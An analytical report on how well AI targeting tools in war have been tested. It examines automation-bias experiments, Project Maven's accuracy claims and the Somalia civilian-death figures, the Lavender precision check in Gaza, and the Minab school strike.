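The hardest part of these experiments is getting enough data. A model can process millions of test images, but Helmer and colleagues expect that most systems will have tens of human testers at best. Suppose 30 operators each review 20 outputs from software that is wrong 3% of the time. Together they will see about 18 wrong outputs. If they catch nine, the catch rate is 50%, with a confidence interval from about 26% to 74%, which is too wide to show whether the human check works.

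Testers can get around this by planting extra errors, as Horowitz and Kahn did when they made half of all advice wrong. But people who notice many errors may become more careful than in normal use. A review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found more automation bias with aids that were constantly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. Users of a more accurate model could therefore miss a larger share of its errors. Testers would need some long, expensive sessions in which errors are as rare as they are in service.

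In another Air Force trial, described by AFCEA, the organisers compared suggestions from the Pentagon's Maven Smart System with courses of action that operators had devised without relying on it. This gives testers a baseline for the crew's unaided decisions. Having operators answer first does not by itself protect against automation bias, since participants in both the drone and aircraft experiments also did so, and many still changed their answers after bad advice.

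### From simulations to operations

No participant in these experiments could kill anyone, and none faced punishment for a mistake. The students received course credit, the online adults $4.50, and the cadets a bonus worth 0.1% of the points in their course. Real stakes might make people check a system's recommendation more carefully, but they might equally make people more willing to defer to it, since they could partly blame the system if the decision turned out badly. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had strong reasons to be careful and still accepted a wrong label, but one case is not enough to establish which effect is usually stronger.

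The experiments also differ from military use in training, time and practice. Serving analysts know their subject better than the public does, and the cadets' results suggest that this helps. But an analyst may have only a short time to review each machine-selected target, and may have used the same system for months and seen it be right many times. The published experiments lasted minutes, and the DASH trials two weeks. The reversal rates of 58% and 67% from the drone simulation are not reliable estimates of how often soldiers follow bad advice, but they show that it is unsafe to assume, without testing, that a human reviewer will catch a system's mistakes.

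The aircraft experiments also leave out errors of omission, because participants always saw the aircraft before they saw the advice. This gap will matter more if the Air Force's plans succeed. Ohlund told SIGNAL Media that crews are moving towards having the computer make all the recommendations and sort them by priority, while people make some final decisions. People working that way may never see an option or warning sign that the software ranked too low.

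The DASH trials involved real military users but were less independent. The team that ran them is also developing the Air Force's new command network, and most of the published results come from its own officers and an Air Force public affairs office. This calls for caution but does not prove bias, and both General Claude and Ohlund volunteered facts that made the software look less impressive. The Air Force could remove much of the doubt by publishing the scoring rules and every tool's results, and by having outside judges score the plans without knowing who or what produced them.

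Even then, a high score would not rule out misidentified targets. Crews and software in DASH 2 started with targets that someone had already identified, and were scored on how well they chose the weapon. If the identification was wrong, a valid plan would still send that weapon to the wrong place.

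## Project Maven in exercises and in Somalia

The Pentagon set up Project Maven in 2017 to automate part of the identification work that DASH 2 assumed was already done. It began with image models that search drone video for people and vehicles, and grew into the Maven Smart System, which US forces have used in the war against Iran. There is little public evidence on how well Maven works. It consists mainly of a few accuracy figures from 2024, a comparison of staff numbers from Army exercises, and a count of civilian deaths in Somalia before and after the image models were introduced there.

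### From drone video to the Maven Smart System

In the 2010s US forces were filming more drone video than their analysts could watch. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) gives the example of five people who stared at video feeds all day and still missed a lot. Much of what outsiders know about Project Maven's early results comes from a 2026 book about the project by Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter.

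Drew Cukor, a Marine colonel, proposed using software to search the video. According to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book, a colleague of Cukor's paid a startup $120,000 for a demonstration model that put a white dot on the screen whenever a particular object appeared. Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work approved the project in April 2017 and wanted models in the field by the end of the year.

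Maven's image models perform automatic target recognition on satellite images and single frames of video, marking and labelling objects such as people, vehicles and ships. They do not work out who a person is or why a vehicle is there.

The Maven Smart System puts these detections on a map with other information. Google worked on the early models and was meant to build the map too, but it decided not to renew its contract after thousands of employees protested in 2018. Cukor then turned to Palantir. In the version Manson saw, yellow boxes marked possible targets, and blue boxes marked schools, hospitals and friendly forces. The system now draws on about 179 data feeds. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) explains that it also sends a proposed target through the chain of command for approval, passes it to a firing unit and stores the damage assessment. The system therefore supports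 most of the kill chain, but people still make the formal decisions.

A wrong strike could result from a mislabelled image, an outdated position in another data feed or a hasty approval, but the published accuracy figures cover only the image models.

### 60% against 84%

According to Bloomberg's *Inside Project Maven, the US Military’s Mysterious AI Project* (2024), people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank about 84% of the time, while Maven was correct closer to 60% of the time. The corps, based in North Carolina, was Maven's largest test bed.

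These figures are hard to interpret because it is unclear how many tanks the test included, whether the soldiers and the software saw the same images, how long the soldiers had, or where the testers set the software's threshold. If there were only 20 tanks, for instance, the software identified 12 and the soldiers about 17, and a difference that small could be due to chance.

It is also unclear which measure the 60% refers to. If it is recall, Maven's precision depends on a false positive rate that Bloomberg does not give. With the 5% false positive rate and 1% base rate from the earlier example, only about 11% of Maven's flags would be correct. If the 60% is precision, it does not show how many tanks Maven missed.

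The comparison also does not show how well people do with Maven's help. Suppose both figures are recall, and the analysts and the software make independent mistakes. If the analysts search every image themselves and also check Maven's flags, at least one of the two will spot about 94% of the tanks (1 − 0.16 × 0.4). If the analysts look only at what Maven flags, they will identify about 50% (0.84 × 0.6), fewer than either would find alone. So the same model could increase or reduce the number of tanks found, depending on how the unit organises its work.

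Mark Munsell, an official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which took over most of Maven in 2023, told Bloomberg that Maven's biggest advantage was scale. This is a reasonable defence of its mediocre score, because an analyst who recognises 84% of tanks but has time for only a tenth of the images will find about 8% of all the tanks. Software that searches every image will find 60%. But someone still has to check what the software flags, and the time this takes depends on the false positive rate, which is unreported.

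Maven's accuracy was much lower in unfamiliar conditions. Experts told Manson that it could fall to 30% when an image contained snow or cloud, or when the model was looking for a new type of object. Bloomberg links this to the fact that much US military imagery came from the Middle East. However, Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) gives a figure below 30% for desert terrain such as western Iraq, where the weather can change the landscape abruptly. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), which summarises an article in The Intercept, reports from Manson's book that the first models' accuracy was below 30% in new terrain and sometimes below 10%. These figures probably describe different models on different tasks, but they all fit the pattern of distribution shift seen in the radar benchmarks.

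The 2024 figures are now out of date. During the first ten months of American support for Ukraine, the Maven Smart System went through more than 50 rounds of improvement, and Manson told Bateman that companies retrained models overnight on pictures of Russian tanks. More recent figures mostly measure use and speed, and none of those cited here is an error rate. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then director of the NGA, said in 2025 that Maven had 20,000 active users, according to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco. GZERO Media (2026) reports Manson's finding that the system could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included language models and 5,000 afterwards.

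Manson gave Bateman one newer indication of accuracy in March 2026, saying that target recognition on board drones had not been successful and that Maven models adapted for the purpose could only sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer. Part of the difficulty was fitting the models onto different drones, so this is weak evidence of how well Maven now works on satellite images. In an NPR interview with Burnett and Kelly (2026), Manson said that people had claimed the military could control errors rather well, but that the claim needed continual testing.

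### Twenty people and 2,000

The 18th Airborne Corps developed the Maven Smart System through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write that the first experiment, in August 2020, did not go especially well. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes an exercise that summer in which the software scanned satellite images and suggested a decommissioned tank as a target. Soldiers confirmed the choice, and the system sent a message to a rocket launcher. Later exercises brought in the other services and NATO members.

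Probasco reports the best-known result, that the corps, with about 20 people, matched the performance of the targeting cell that handled urgent targets during the 2003 war in Iraq. That cell had more than 2,000 staff and a reputation as the most efficient in US military history. Whitworth later said that the team of 20 had exceeded the earlier cell's performance, according to Airwars.

It is hard to tell what "performance" included, because Probasco was studying how the Army developed the software and considered it inappropriate to publish details of a system in operational use. General Michael Kurilla, who commanded the corps, judged the developers' progress by how efficient targeting was, which usually means how many targets a team handles, how quickly, and with how many people. Similarly, C4ISRNET reports that the corps can now pass on a target in under a minute.

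Such measures count output, whether or not it is correct. Two teams of 20 that each approved 100 targets an hour would get the same score for speed and staffing, even if 95 of one team's approvals were correct and only 60 of the other's. If the less accurate team skipped some checks and approved 120 targets an hour, it would score higher than the more accurate one.

The staff numbers may not be comparable either. The 20 people worked in the targeting cell, but at least 21 companies, and perhaps as many as 70, helped to develop the software. Will Roper, a former defense official who helped to conceive Maven, told Bloomberg that thousands of people had labelled its training images. Much of that work serves many units, so it should not all be attributed to one cell, but the figure of 20 counts only the people who use the system in that cell, and far more are needed to make it work. The 2003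 cell was also working in a war, against people who were trying to hide and among civilians it might kill, whereas the corps finished its exercises by firing at practice targets.

Army leaders hoped that firing units would eventually make 1,000 high-quality decisions an hour, including decisions to reject a target. In a team of 20, each person would have to make 50 decisions an hour, which allows 72 seconds per decision if nobody checks anyone else's work. If two people have to agree on every target, each has 36 seconds. Kraus quotes an officer who already worked at something like this pace, rapidly agreeing with the software's conclusions: "Accept. Accept. Accept."

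A fair comparison would give similar crews the same images, reports and amount of time, with only some crews using the software. The material would include decoys and a realistic number of civilian vehicles. Testers would count the correct and incorrect targets each crew approved, the real targets it missed, and all the staff each method needed. The 2003 cell's work can't be repeated, but if records survive, investigators could check what share of its targets were correct.

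Scarlet Dragon would be a good place to start counting correct and incorrect flags, because the organisers know where they have put the practice targets. The exercise already brings users and developers together every 90 days. Probasco writes that soldiers once noticed an algorithm doing worse as the weather changed and worked with the developers to improve it. With a count, the corps could measure how far performance had fallen and whether the repair had worked. It would also catch declines too gradual for a soldier to notice.

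### The first models in Somalia

Maven's first models reached Somalia in December 2017, two and a half years before these exercises began. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) places them at Baledogle, an airfield that US special forces used in their campaign against the Islamist group al-Shabaab. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), Manson says the project chose Somalia partly because a failure there would upset fewer people. A member of the team also knew a commander there. Colin Carroll, who was in charge of integrating Maven, called Somalia "more of a free-for-all" than the better-known American wars.

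The models worked badly in Somalia, even though their developers had first trained them on thousands of hours of Somali drone footage. A model processed each frame of video separately, so its marks flickered as it detected an object in one frame and missed it in the next. It also marked far too many things. The analysts found the marks distracting and soon stopped using the models. Kraus writes that the operators disconnected the software altogether.

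The project then sent someone who understood the analysts' work and could persuade them to try again. They experimented with the display, since a solid blob over a person might hide a weapon that an outlined box would leave visible. During a live raid, a model detected someone hiding in the bushes whom the analysts had all missed, and some of the doubters began to change their minds. But Maven's detections were wrong more than half the time, according to Kraus. Manson told Hendrix that the technology remained "extremely shonky for years after that".

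A model can produce a useful detection and still have a high error rate, since a low threshold makes both more likely. But one memorable success does not show whether the model helped overall. That would require comparing all its useful detections with the time analysts spent on false alarms and anything they overlooked as a result.

### Civilian deaths before and after December 2017

*When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) compares alleged US strikes in Somalia in the two years before Maven arrived with those in the two years after. The Intercept published the analysis in November 2026 in collaboration with Airwars, a British group that records civilian harm and supplied the data. The first three columns below show figures from Bot Mutiny's summary, except for deaths per strike, which are calculated from the other rows.

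| | Two years before | Two years after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 | × 2.4 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 | × 3.2 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | × 1.3 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 | × 1.4 or more |

Most of the additional deaths came from the increase in strikes. If the average number of civilian deaths per strike had not changed, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. That accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the other 19 came from a rise in that average.

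It is less certain that individual strikes became more dangerous for civilians. The published ratios imply that about nine of the 64 earlier strikes harmed civilians, as did at least 31 of the 153 later ones. If the risk per strike had stayed the same, a gap this large would appear by chance about a quarter of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of about 4 percentage points to a rise of about 17 percentage points. This rough calculation probably understates the uncertainty, because it treats strikes as independent, while strikes in the same battle share intelligence and circumstances. Chance is a much less plausible explanation for the rise from 64 strikes to 153.

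Maven could in principle have caused that rise. One of its purposes is to find more targets and speed up targeting, as Shabibi points out, and more strikes would mean more deaths even if each strike were just as accurate. Maven could also have made individual strikes worse if analysts had trusted false detections, or better if it had shown them civilians they would otherwise have missed. The totals alone can't separate these effects from everything else that changed in Somalia.

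### Rules, tempo and records

The most important other change was to the rules for strikes. In March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, President Donald Trump designated parts of Somalia an area of "active hostilities". Until then, according to The Nation's *Inside the Secretive US Air Campaign In Somalia*, US forces could generally target suspected members of al-Shabaab only if they posed a threat to the United States. Now they could kill anyone they judged to be a member, with less coordination between military and intelligence agencies. Bot Mutiny adds that the earlier rules had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration also let lower-ranking commanders approve strikes, and the military began using private contractors more.

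These changes would likely produce more strikes and more civilian deaths even without new software. They also complicate the two-year comparison, because the "before" period combines about 15 months under the old rules with about nine under the new ones. A more informative comparison would divide the record into three periods: old rules without Maven, new rules without Maven, and new rules with Maven.

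Amnesty International's figures allow a rough version of this test for the number of strikes. Amnesty counted 34 US strikes in 2017 after the new designation, a rate of about 45 a year. In 2018, the first full year with Maven in Somalia, it counted 47. The surge had therefore begun before Maven arrived, and the pace hardly changed the following year. Strikes became much more frequent in early 2019, with 24 in two months. Analysts had by then had over a year to get used to the software, so Maven may have contributed to this increase. Amnesty's totals are lower than Airwars's, and the two series should not be mixed.

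December 2017 is also an awkward start date for AI targeting because operators at Baledogle disconnected Maven, which could not have influenced strikes while it was disconnected. It is unclear exactly when they started using it again or how often, so the "after" period includes an unknown number of months in which Maven was present but unused.

The death counts are also uncertain. Airwars took much of its pre-2019 data from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, according to its *US Forces in Somalia*. In early 2020, Airwars published its own record, which replaced the Bureau's estimate of 10 to 58 civilian deaths since 2007 with 71 to 139, using newly released documents and paying more attention to ground operations. The minimum counts in the 2026 analysis add up to 104 for four years, more than the 2020 minimum of 71 for the whole period since 2007. Either Airwars has found more evidence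 since then or it is counting differently. If newer strikes left more evidence, or if researchers looked harder at them, part of the rise in recorded deaths may be due to increased reporting.

Others counted far fewer deaths. Defense One (2019) cites the think tank New America's estimate of two to 18 civilian casualties since 2017. US Africa Command (AFRICOM), which runs the campaign, at first admitted only two deaths and later four, according to The War Horse's *The Surge Nobody's Talking About*. All four occurred in 2018 and 2019, so even the official count rose from zero to four after Maven arrived, but these numbers are too small to be strong evidence of a change. AFRICOM knew of more allegations than it accepted. The Intercept (2020) obtained internal documents showing that the command had tracked seven reports of attacks that allegedly killed or wounded at least 18 civilians in the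 first half of 2019.

Shabibi does not claim to have isolated Maven's effect. The Intercept's article names several of these other causes and says that drawing significant conclusions about AI's role is "nigh impossible" while the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it. The headline is accurate about timing, though many readers will probably take it as a claim about cause.

The article also makes a more careful claim, that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm, which is a fair challenge to people who say it did. Kraus quotes a Maven team member who asserted that ten civilians killed by a US drone strike in Kabul in 2021 would have lived if the military had adopted Maven's technology sooner. Nobody has tested that assertion either. But the Somali figures don't show that Maven failed to reduce harm, because under the looser rules even more civilians might have died without it.

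### Finding out which strikes used Maven

A better study would need a record for each strike of whether a Maven model was running, whether it flagged the target, and whether the flag changed anyone's decision. Researchers could then compare strikes under the same rules and against similar targets. Because Maven spread gradually, reaching more than 60 sites in 2018, they could also compare sites that already had it with sites still waiting for it, provided the project did not send it first to places where fighting was about to intensify.

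The military has not published such a record, and a complete one probably does not exist. Shabibi writes that the number of Maven-assisted strikes in Iraq and Syria remains classified. In February 2024 the US struck more than 85 targets in those countries, and Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of US Central Command, told Bloomberg that computer vision had helped identify threats there. The military later accepted that it had unintentionally killed a civilian in the operation. Airwars identified the victim as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student in Iraq.

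When Airwars and The Independent asked whether AI had contributed to the mistake, a Central Command spokesperson said there was "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process", then said the command had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes Moore had described. These answers are compatible only if "no indication" means that nobody had kept a record, and the lack of a record is not evidence that the analysts worked without AI.

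Investigations of individual strikes would be the natural place to record any use of AI. The Nation's *The US Military Ignores and Neglects the Civilian Victims* reports that the US military investigated a strike on 1 April 2018 that killed a Somali woman and child. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of the military's civilian harm assessments and reports that they have not covered any technology used to choose the target.

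Bot Mutiny notes that The Intercept's article on Somalia contains no response from the Pentagon. The article does quote a Palantir spokesperson, who called Maven's technology critical to protecting civilians in war but gave no figures in the quoted remarks. In November 2025, an AFRICOM spokesman who was asked about other strikes said the command "takes all allegations of civilian harm seriously" and assesses them using all available information (*US Launches a Series of Airstrikes in Somalia, Civilians Reported Killed*). However, *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that the command stopped publishing casualty estimates and civilian harm assessments in 2025. A comparison like Shabibi's would therefore be harder to make for the current campaign, even though it involves more strikes.

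Evidence from a single attack can sometimes link software to harm more directly than totals can. In October 2019, during the US raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Barisha, Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. Shabibi, drawing on Manson's book, writes that the ground commander then called in an attack. Barakat, a survivor, told NPR that he and two friends were driving home from work at an olive press. The attack killed both friends and blew off his right arm.

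The US military rejected Barakat's claim and has never released the results of a second review. If his account is right, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, and the fatal mistake was about who was in it. A test of the image model would have counted the detection as a true positive.

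## The accuracy check on Lavender in Gaza

Maven's image models mark people and vehicles but do not identify individuals. *'Lavender'* (2024), an investigation by +972 Magazine and its Hebrew sister publication Local Call, reports that the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) used software called Lavender to do this in Gaza. Officers reportedly checked a sample of its results, found that 90% were correct, and then relied on it to choose people to bomb. The 90% figure is one of very few published accuracy figures for a targeting system used in war. It comes from anonymous intelligence officers, and the IDF denies much of what they said.

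### The officers' account

The journalist Yuval Abraham interviewed six intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked with AI targeting tools. They said Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be active in the military wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It learned the characteristics of known members and searched the rest of the population for the same traits. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, describes a similar system without naming Lavender. The book's examples of suspicious characteristics include sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant and changing phones every few months.

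In the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), the computer scientist Rainer Rehak calls Lavender's training method positive-unlabelled learning. The developers have a small group of confirmed militants, and everyone else is unlabelled. Such a model can learn who resembles a militant without any examples of confirmed civilians.

About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected. They found Lavender 90% accurate at identifying "affiliation with Hamas". The army then allowed officers to adopt its lists without examining the intelligence behind each name.

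Four of the officers said that Lavender had marked some 37,000 people. One of them, a senior officer whom the article calls B., said that this number was the peak and that it changed all the time. Some later accounts omit that detail, including a legal analysis from the Lieber Institute at West Point, which cites +972 for "at least 37,000". The article's best-known figure, 20 seconds of human review per target, comes from B. alone.

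### The IDF's account

The Guardian published the IDF's reply in full as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024). The IDF said it had no AI system that identifies terrorists or "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people its forces were allowed to attack. It also denied having a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

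The IDF (2024) gives more detail in an article last updated in October 2026. An analyst must identify each target, an authorised intelligence officer must approve the identification, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. A person's presence in the database is not sufficient grounds for an attack, however accurate the database is. The IDF argues that its tools reduce mistakes by helping analysts find the relevant intelligence.

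Much of this describes what the rules require, while the officers described what they did, so both accounts could be partly true. But they conflict directly over whether the army itself dropped the requirement for an independent check, and they also disagree over whether it used a system to predict who was a militant. +972 obtained footage of a 2023 lecture in which the head of Unit 8200's AI centre described ranking people by their similarity to known militants and choosing a threshold. The quoted remarks do not name Lavender, but they are hard to reconcile with a denial that the IDF used any such system.

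Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), which compares the two accounts, notes that the IDF does not appear to deny using technology to produce targets on a large scale. Neither of the IDF's texts mentions the sample or gives an error rate. The British defence think tank RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that outsiders cannot fully judge the reports without access to the IDF's systems. Even if officers carried out the check exactly as +972 reported, the result is less informative than it sounds.

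### 270 correct out of 300

The checkers looked only at people whom Lavender had marked, so they were estimating its precision, the share of those people who really were what the software said. +972 does not give the exact size of the sample. Suppose it was 300 and 270 were correct. The estimated precision p is 0.90, and an approximate 95% confidence interval is:

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n) = 0.90 ± 1.96 × √(0.90 × 0.10 / 300) = 0.90 ± 0.034

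The interval for Lavender's accuracy is roughly 87% to 93%. If Lavender marked 37,000 people and 10% were mistakes, it marked 3,700 people wrongly, with a range of about 2,400 to 5,000. +972 does not report how many of the wrongly marked people the IDF attacked or killed.

Gaza had about 2.3 million residents, so even if 40,000 were militants, the same 3,700 mistakes would have given Lavender a false positive rate of only about 0.16%. That is about a thirtieth of the 5% rate in the earlier base-rate example, but it still puts thousands of non-militants on the list.

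Checking a sample of marked people cannot show how many militants the software missed. If there were 40,000 militants and the software correctly marked 33,300 of them, the other 6,700 would be among more than two million unmarked residents. A random sample of 300 unmarked people would contain about one militant.

The 90% accuracy figure also has no human baseline. B. defended Lavender by arguing that a statistical system was more trustworthy than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. That is a serious argument, but testing it would require knowing how often analysts erred when they chose the same kind of target without Lavender, and +972 does not report that.

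### The labels behind the score

Scoring a sample requires knowing the right answers. Lavender's checkers had to decide from intelligence whether a person belonged to Hamas, whereas MSTAR's creators knew which vehicle was in front of the radar. +972 does not explain what evidence the checkers used.

If the checkers relied on the same phone records as the software, they probably repeated some of its mistakes. B. said that most of Lavender's errors arose when a militant gave his phone to a son, an older brother or someone else. A checker who read only old messages from that phone could easily confirm the wrong man.

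Suppose the checkers confirmed every real militant but also confirmed half of the people whom Lavender had marked by mistake. If p is the true precision, the score they would report is:

Reported precision = p + 0.5 × (1 − p)

A reported 90% would then mean a true precision of 80%, and the number of mistakes among 37,000 people would double to 7,400. Strict checkers could cause the opposite error. If they never confirmed a civilian as a militant but missed 5% of real militants, a reported 90% would mean a true precision of almost 95%. A larger sample would not correct either error, because it would only reduce the random variation in the estimate.

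The definition of a correct answer is also unclear. +972 says the check was about affiliation with Hamas, but later treats the other 10% as people outside Hamas's military wing. Affiliation is broader than membership of the military wing, because Hamas also governed Gaza and employed police officers and civil defence workers. If 20 of the 270 "correct" people were such employees, precision for the military wing would be 250 out of 300, or 83%, with about 6,200 mistakes among 37,000 people.

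A source who had worked with Lavender's data science team said that its training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, and that the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely. If the people checking Lavender's accuracy used the same loose definition, they would have counted some of the resulting errors as correct identifications.

The IDF's rules allow attacks on members of an organised armed group, such as Hamas's military wing, and on people who participate directly in hostilities. Affiliation with Hamas alone does not meet that standard. An attack on someone correctly labelled as a fighter can still be unlawful if it would cause excessive civilian harm or if the attackers failed to take the necessary precautions.

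### Lower thresholds on slow days

B. said that on days without enough targets, "we attacked at a lower threshold". At times the army also used a broader definition of a Hamas operative, and Lavender then flagged police officers and civil defence workers. A precision estimate applies only to the threshold and definition in use when the checkers drew the sample. +972 does not report that anyone repeated the check after either one changed.

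In an invented example, the checkers draw their sample when Lavender has marked 20,000 people, and a lower threshold then adds 17,000 more.

| | People marked | Mistakes | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the original threshold | 20,000 | 2,000 | 90% |
| Added by the lower threshold | 17,000 | 6,800 | 60% |
| Total | 37,000 | 8,800 | 76% |

The overall precision of 76% is already poor, but an officer looking for new targets when there are few would be choosing from the added group, in which four in ten people are wrongly identified.

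The National's *Data-driven deaths* (2025) reports that Israeli target officers were apparently content with a probability of 80%. This figure and the 90% can both be right. If 80% was the minimum score and the scores were calibrated, the average for everyone above the threshold could well be 90%, but about one in five of the people just above it would still be mistakes.

The data could also have become less reliable as the war went on. Another officer said that Palestinians changed phones all the time, lost contact with relatives and gave devices to friends. Most of Gaza's people had to leave their homes. A sample from the second week of the war cannot show how Lavender performed under those later conditions.

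In a better check, reviewers would have sampled separately from different score ranges, including people just above the threshold. They would not have known anyone's score, and would have used evidence that Lavender had not used. They would have repeated the check whenever the threshold or definition changed.

### Twenty seconds of review

B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and did "dozens" a day. He checked only that the person was a man, usually by listening to a voice. The army assumed that the armed groups had no women in their military wings, so a woman's voice meant that Lavender had made a mistake. This check could not detect the mistake if Lavender had marked a male police officer, or a man using a phone that his militant brother had given him.

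According to B., the army saved time by not requiring officers to review Lavender's assessments independently. On this account, an officer who approved a target after 20 seconds was not breaking any rule, though such a short review looks like automation bias.

Another officer argued that in war there was no time to investigate every junior militant, but there were options between a full investigation and a voice check. At 20 seconds each, 37,000 reviews take about 206 hours. At ten minutes each, they take about 6,200 hours, or 62 hours for each of 100 analysts. It is unknown whether the IDF could have spared that many people or whether ten minutes would have been enough, since the older procedure required officers to cross-check several kinds of evidence.

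### Testimony and denials since 2024

The officers' accounts of the timing do not fully agree. One, whom +972 calls E., said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two at the start of the war. But the army reportedly approved Lavender's lists about two weeks in, and another source said tens of thousands of names went into the tracking software some weeks later, after ground troops had entered Gaza. If E. is right, relatively few strikes may have depended on the 90% check.

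Human Rights Watch (2024) examined four digital tools that the Israeli military was using in Gaza and found that the tools relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. This supports the concern about labels but gives no different error rate. In June 2026, Rehak and the legal researcher Taylor Kate Woodcock published a paper arguing that Lavender's use leads to systematic violations of humanitarian law. They rely on earlier journalism to describe Lavender's data, so the paper adds more legal argument than new evidence about accuracy.

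More testimony came in September 2026 with *NAZA*, a documentary by Abraham and Rachel Szor. Its title is an Israeli military abbreviation for collateral damage. *NAZA* (Abraham and Szor, 2026) describes the killing of civilians in Gaza as "calculated and intentional". The film uses accounts from 24 anonymous military and intelligence personnel, according to Tech Times UK's *New Venice Documentary 'NAZA' Exposes Israel's Targeting Systems in Gaza* (2026). That is four times as many witnesses as in the 2024 investigation, but the same journalist worked on both, so the film is not fully independent confirmation.

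The IDF rejected the allegations on 11 September, saying that nobody could verify the witnesses' identities or whether they had served in the military. Two weeks later a military official told i24NEWS (2026) that targeting has seven stages and that the witnesses had all served in the first, without access to the rest, which implies that the official accepted they were genuine personnel. Their limited access is a reasonable objection to their claims about commanders' decisions, but a weaker one to their claims about how analysts identified people, which happens early in the process.

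On 1 October the IDF published a longer rebuttal, in which it denied letting AI select targets, approving strikes that risked 500 civilian deaths, or ignoring the results of strikes (Ben Kimon, 2026, *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film*).

### Civilian deaths and correct identifications

Two officers said in 2024 that the army allowed strikes expected to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant. B. said the limit later fell to five and then rose again. The army accepted more than 100 on several occasions when the target was a senior commander. The IDF says it assesses every strike individually and does not attack when the expected civilian harm is excessive.

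These limits are decisions about how many deaths to accept, and a classifier test does not measure them. One officer gave the example of a house containing one Hamas member and ten civilians. Suppose the army bombs 100 such houses, everyone inside dies, and Lavender is right about 90 of the 100 men it marked. The strikes kill 90 militants and 1,010 civilians, including the ten men marked by mistake. With perfect identification, the army would bomb only the 90 houses with militants in them and would still kill 900 civilians, about 11% fewer.

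A high civilian death toll is therefore compatible with a high precision score. In the example of the 100 houses, 92% of the dead are civilians even though 90% of the identifications are right. +972 Magazine reported in August 2025 that Israeli intelligence believed it had killed some 8,900 militants by that May, which implied that at least 83% of the dead in Gaza were civilians. That figure covers deaths from every kind of attack and includes people who died near a correctly identified target, so it is not an estimate of Lavender's error rate.

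Gabriel Colodro argues in *Israel’s AI in Gaza, unpacking the claims of NAZA documentary* (The Jerusalem Post) that calculating expected civilian deaths does not show an intention to kill civilians, since commanders need the estimate to limit harm. He points out that even in the 2024 report, strikes depended on a collateral-damage check. Both points are fair, but the dispute is about how high the limits were, how reliable the estimates were, and what commanders did when a strike came close to a limit.

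Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, argues that "accuracy is not the same as restraint", because faster targeting makes far more attacks possible. The IDF said it had attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days, more than twice as many as in the whole 51-day war of 2014. The increase is real, but this comparison cannot separate the effect of software from that of orders to bomb more, a problem shared by the Somalia strike totals used to assess Maven. According to Ben Daniel, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu was demanding more strikes within 48 hours of the war's start and told the army's chief of staff that he did not care about targets.

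Limits on civilian deaths also depend on knowing who is in the building. The 2024 investigation reported that software miscounted the civilians in homes, and that bombs sometimes hit a house when the intended target was elsewhere. In June 2025, +972 reported that the army was declaring neighbourhoods empty before bombing them, using an algorithm it knew to be inaccurate. It also reported that these strikes had killed hundreds of civilians in the preceding weeks. Those deaths could still have occurred if Lavender had identified every militant correctly, because the mistake was about whether the neighbours had left.

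## The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The school stood next to a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) navy and had once been part of it. *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), a Washington Post article carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, reported that the building was on a US target list and that planners may have mistaken it for a military site. The error was therefore probably in identifying the building rather than in aiming the missiles.

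The first strikes on Iran that day landed at about 9:45 a.m., after children had left for school. Staff decided to close the school at around 11 and began phoning parents. Forensic Architecture, a research group at Goldsmiths, University of London, worked with Sky News to reconstruct the attack. It found that the attack on the area began at about 11:22, with nine strikes in a minute and a half, and that the school was the fourth building hit. Some parents who had come to collect their children died there.

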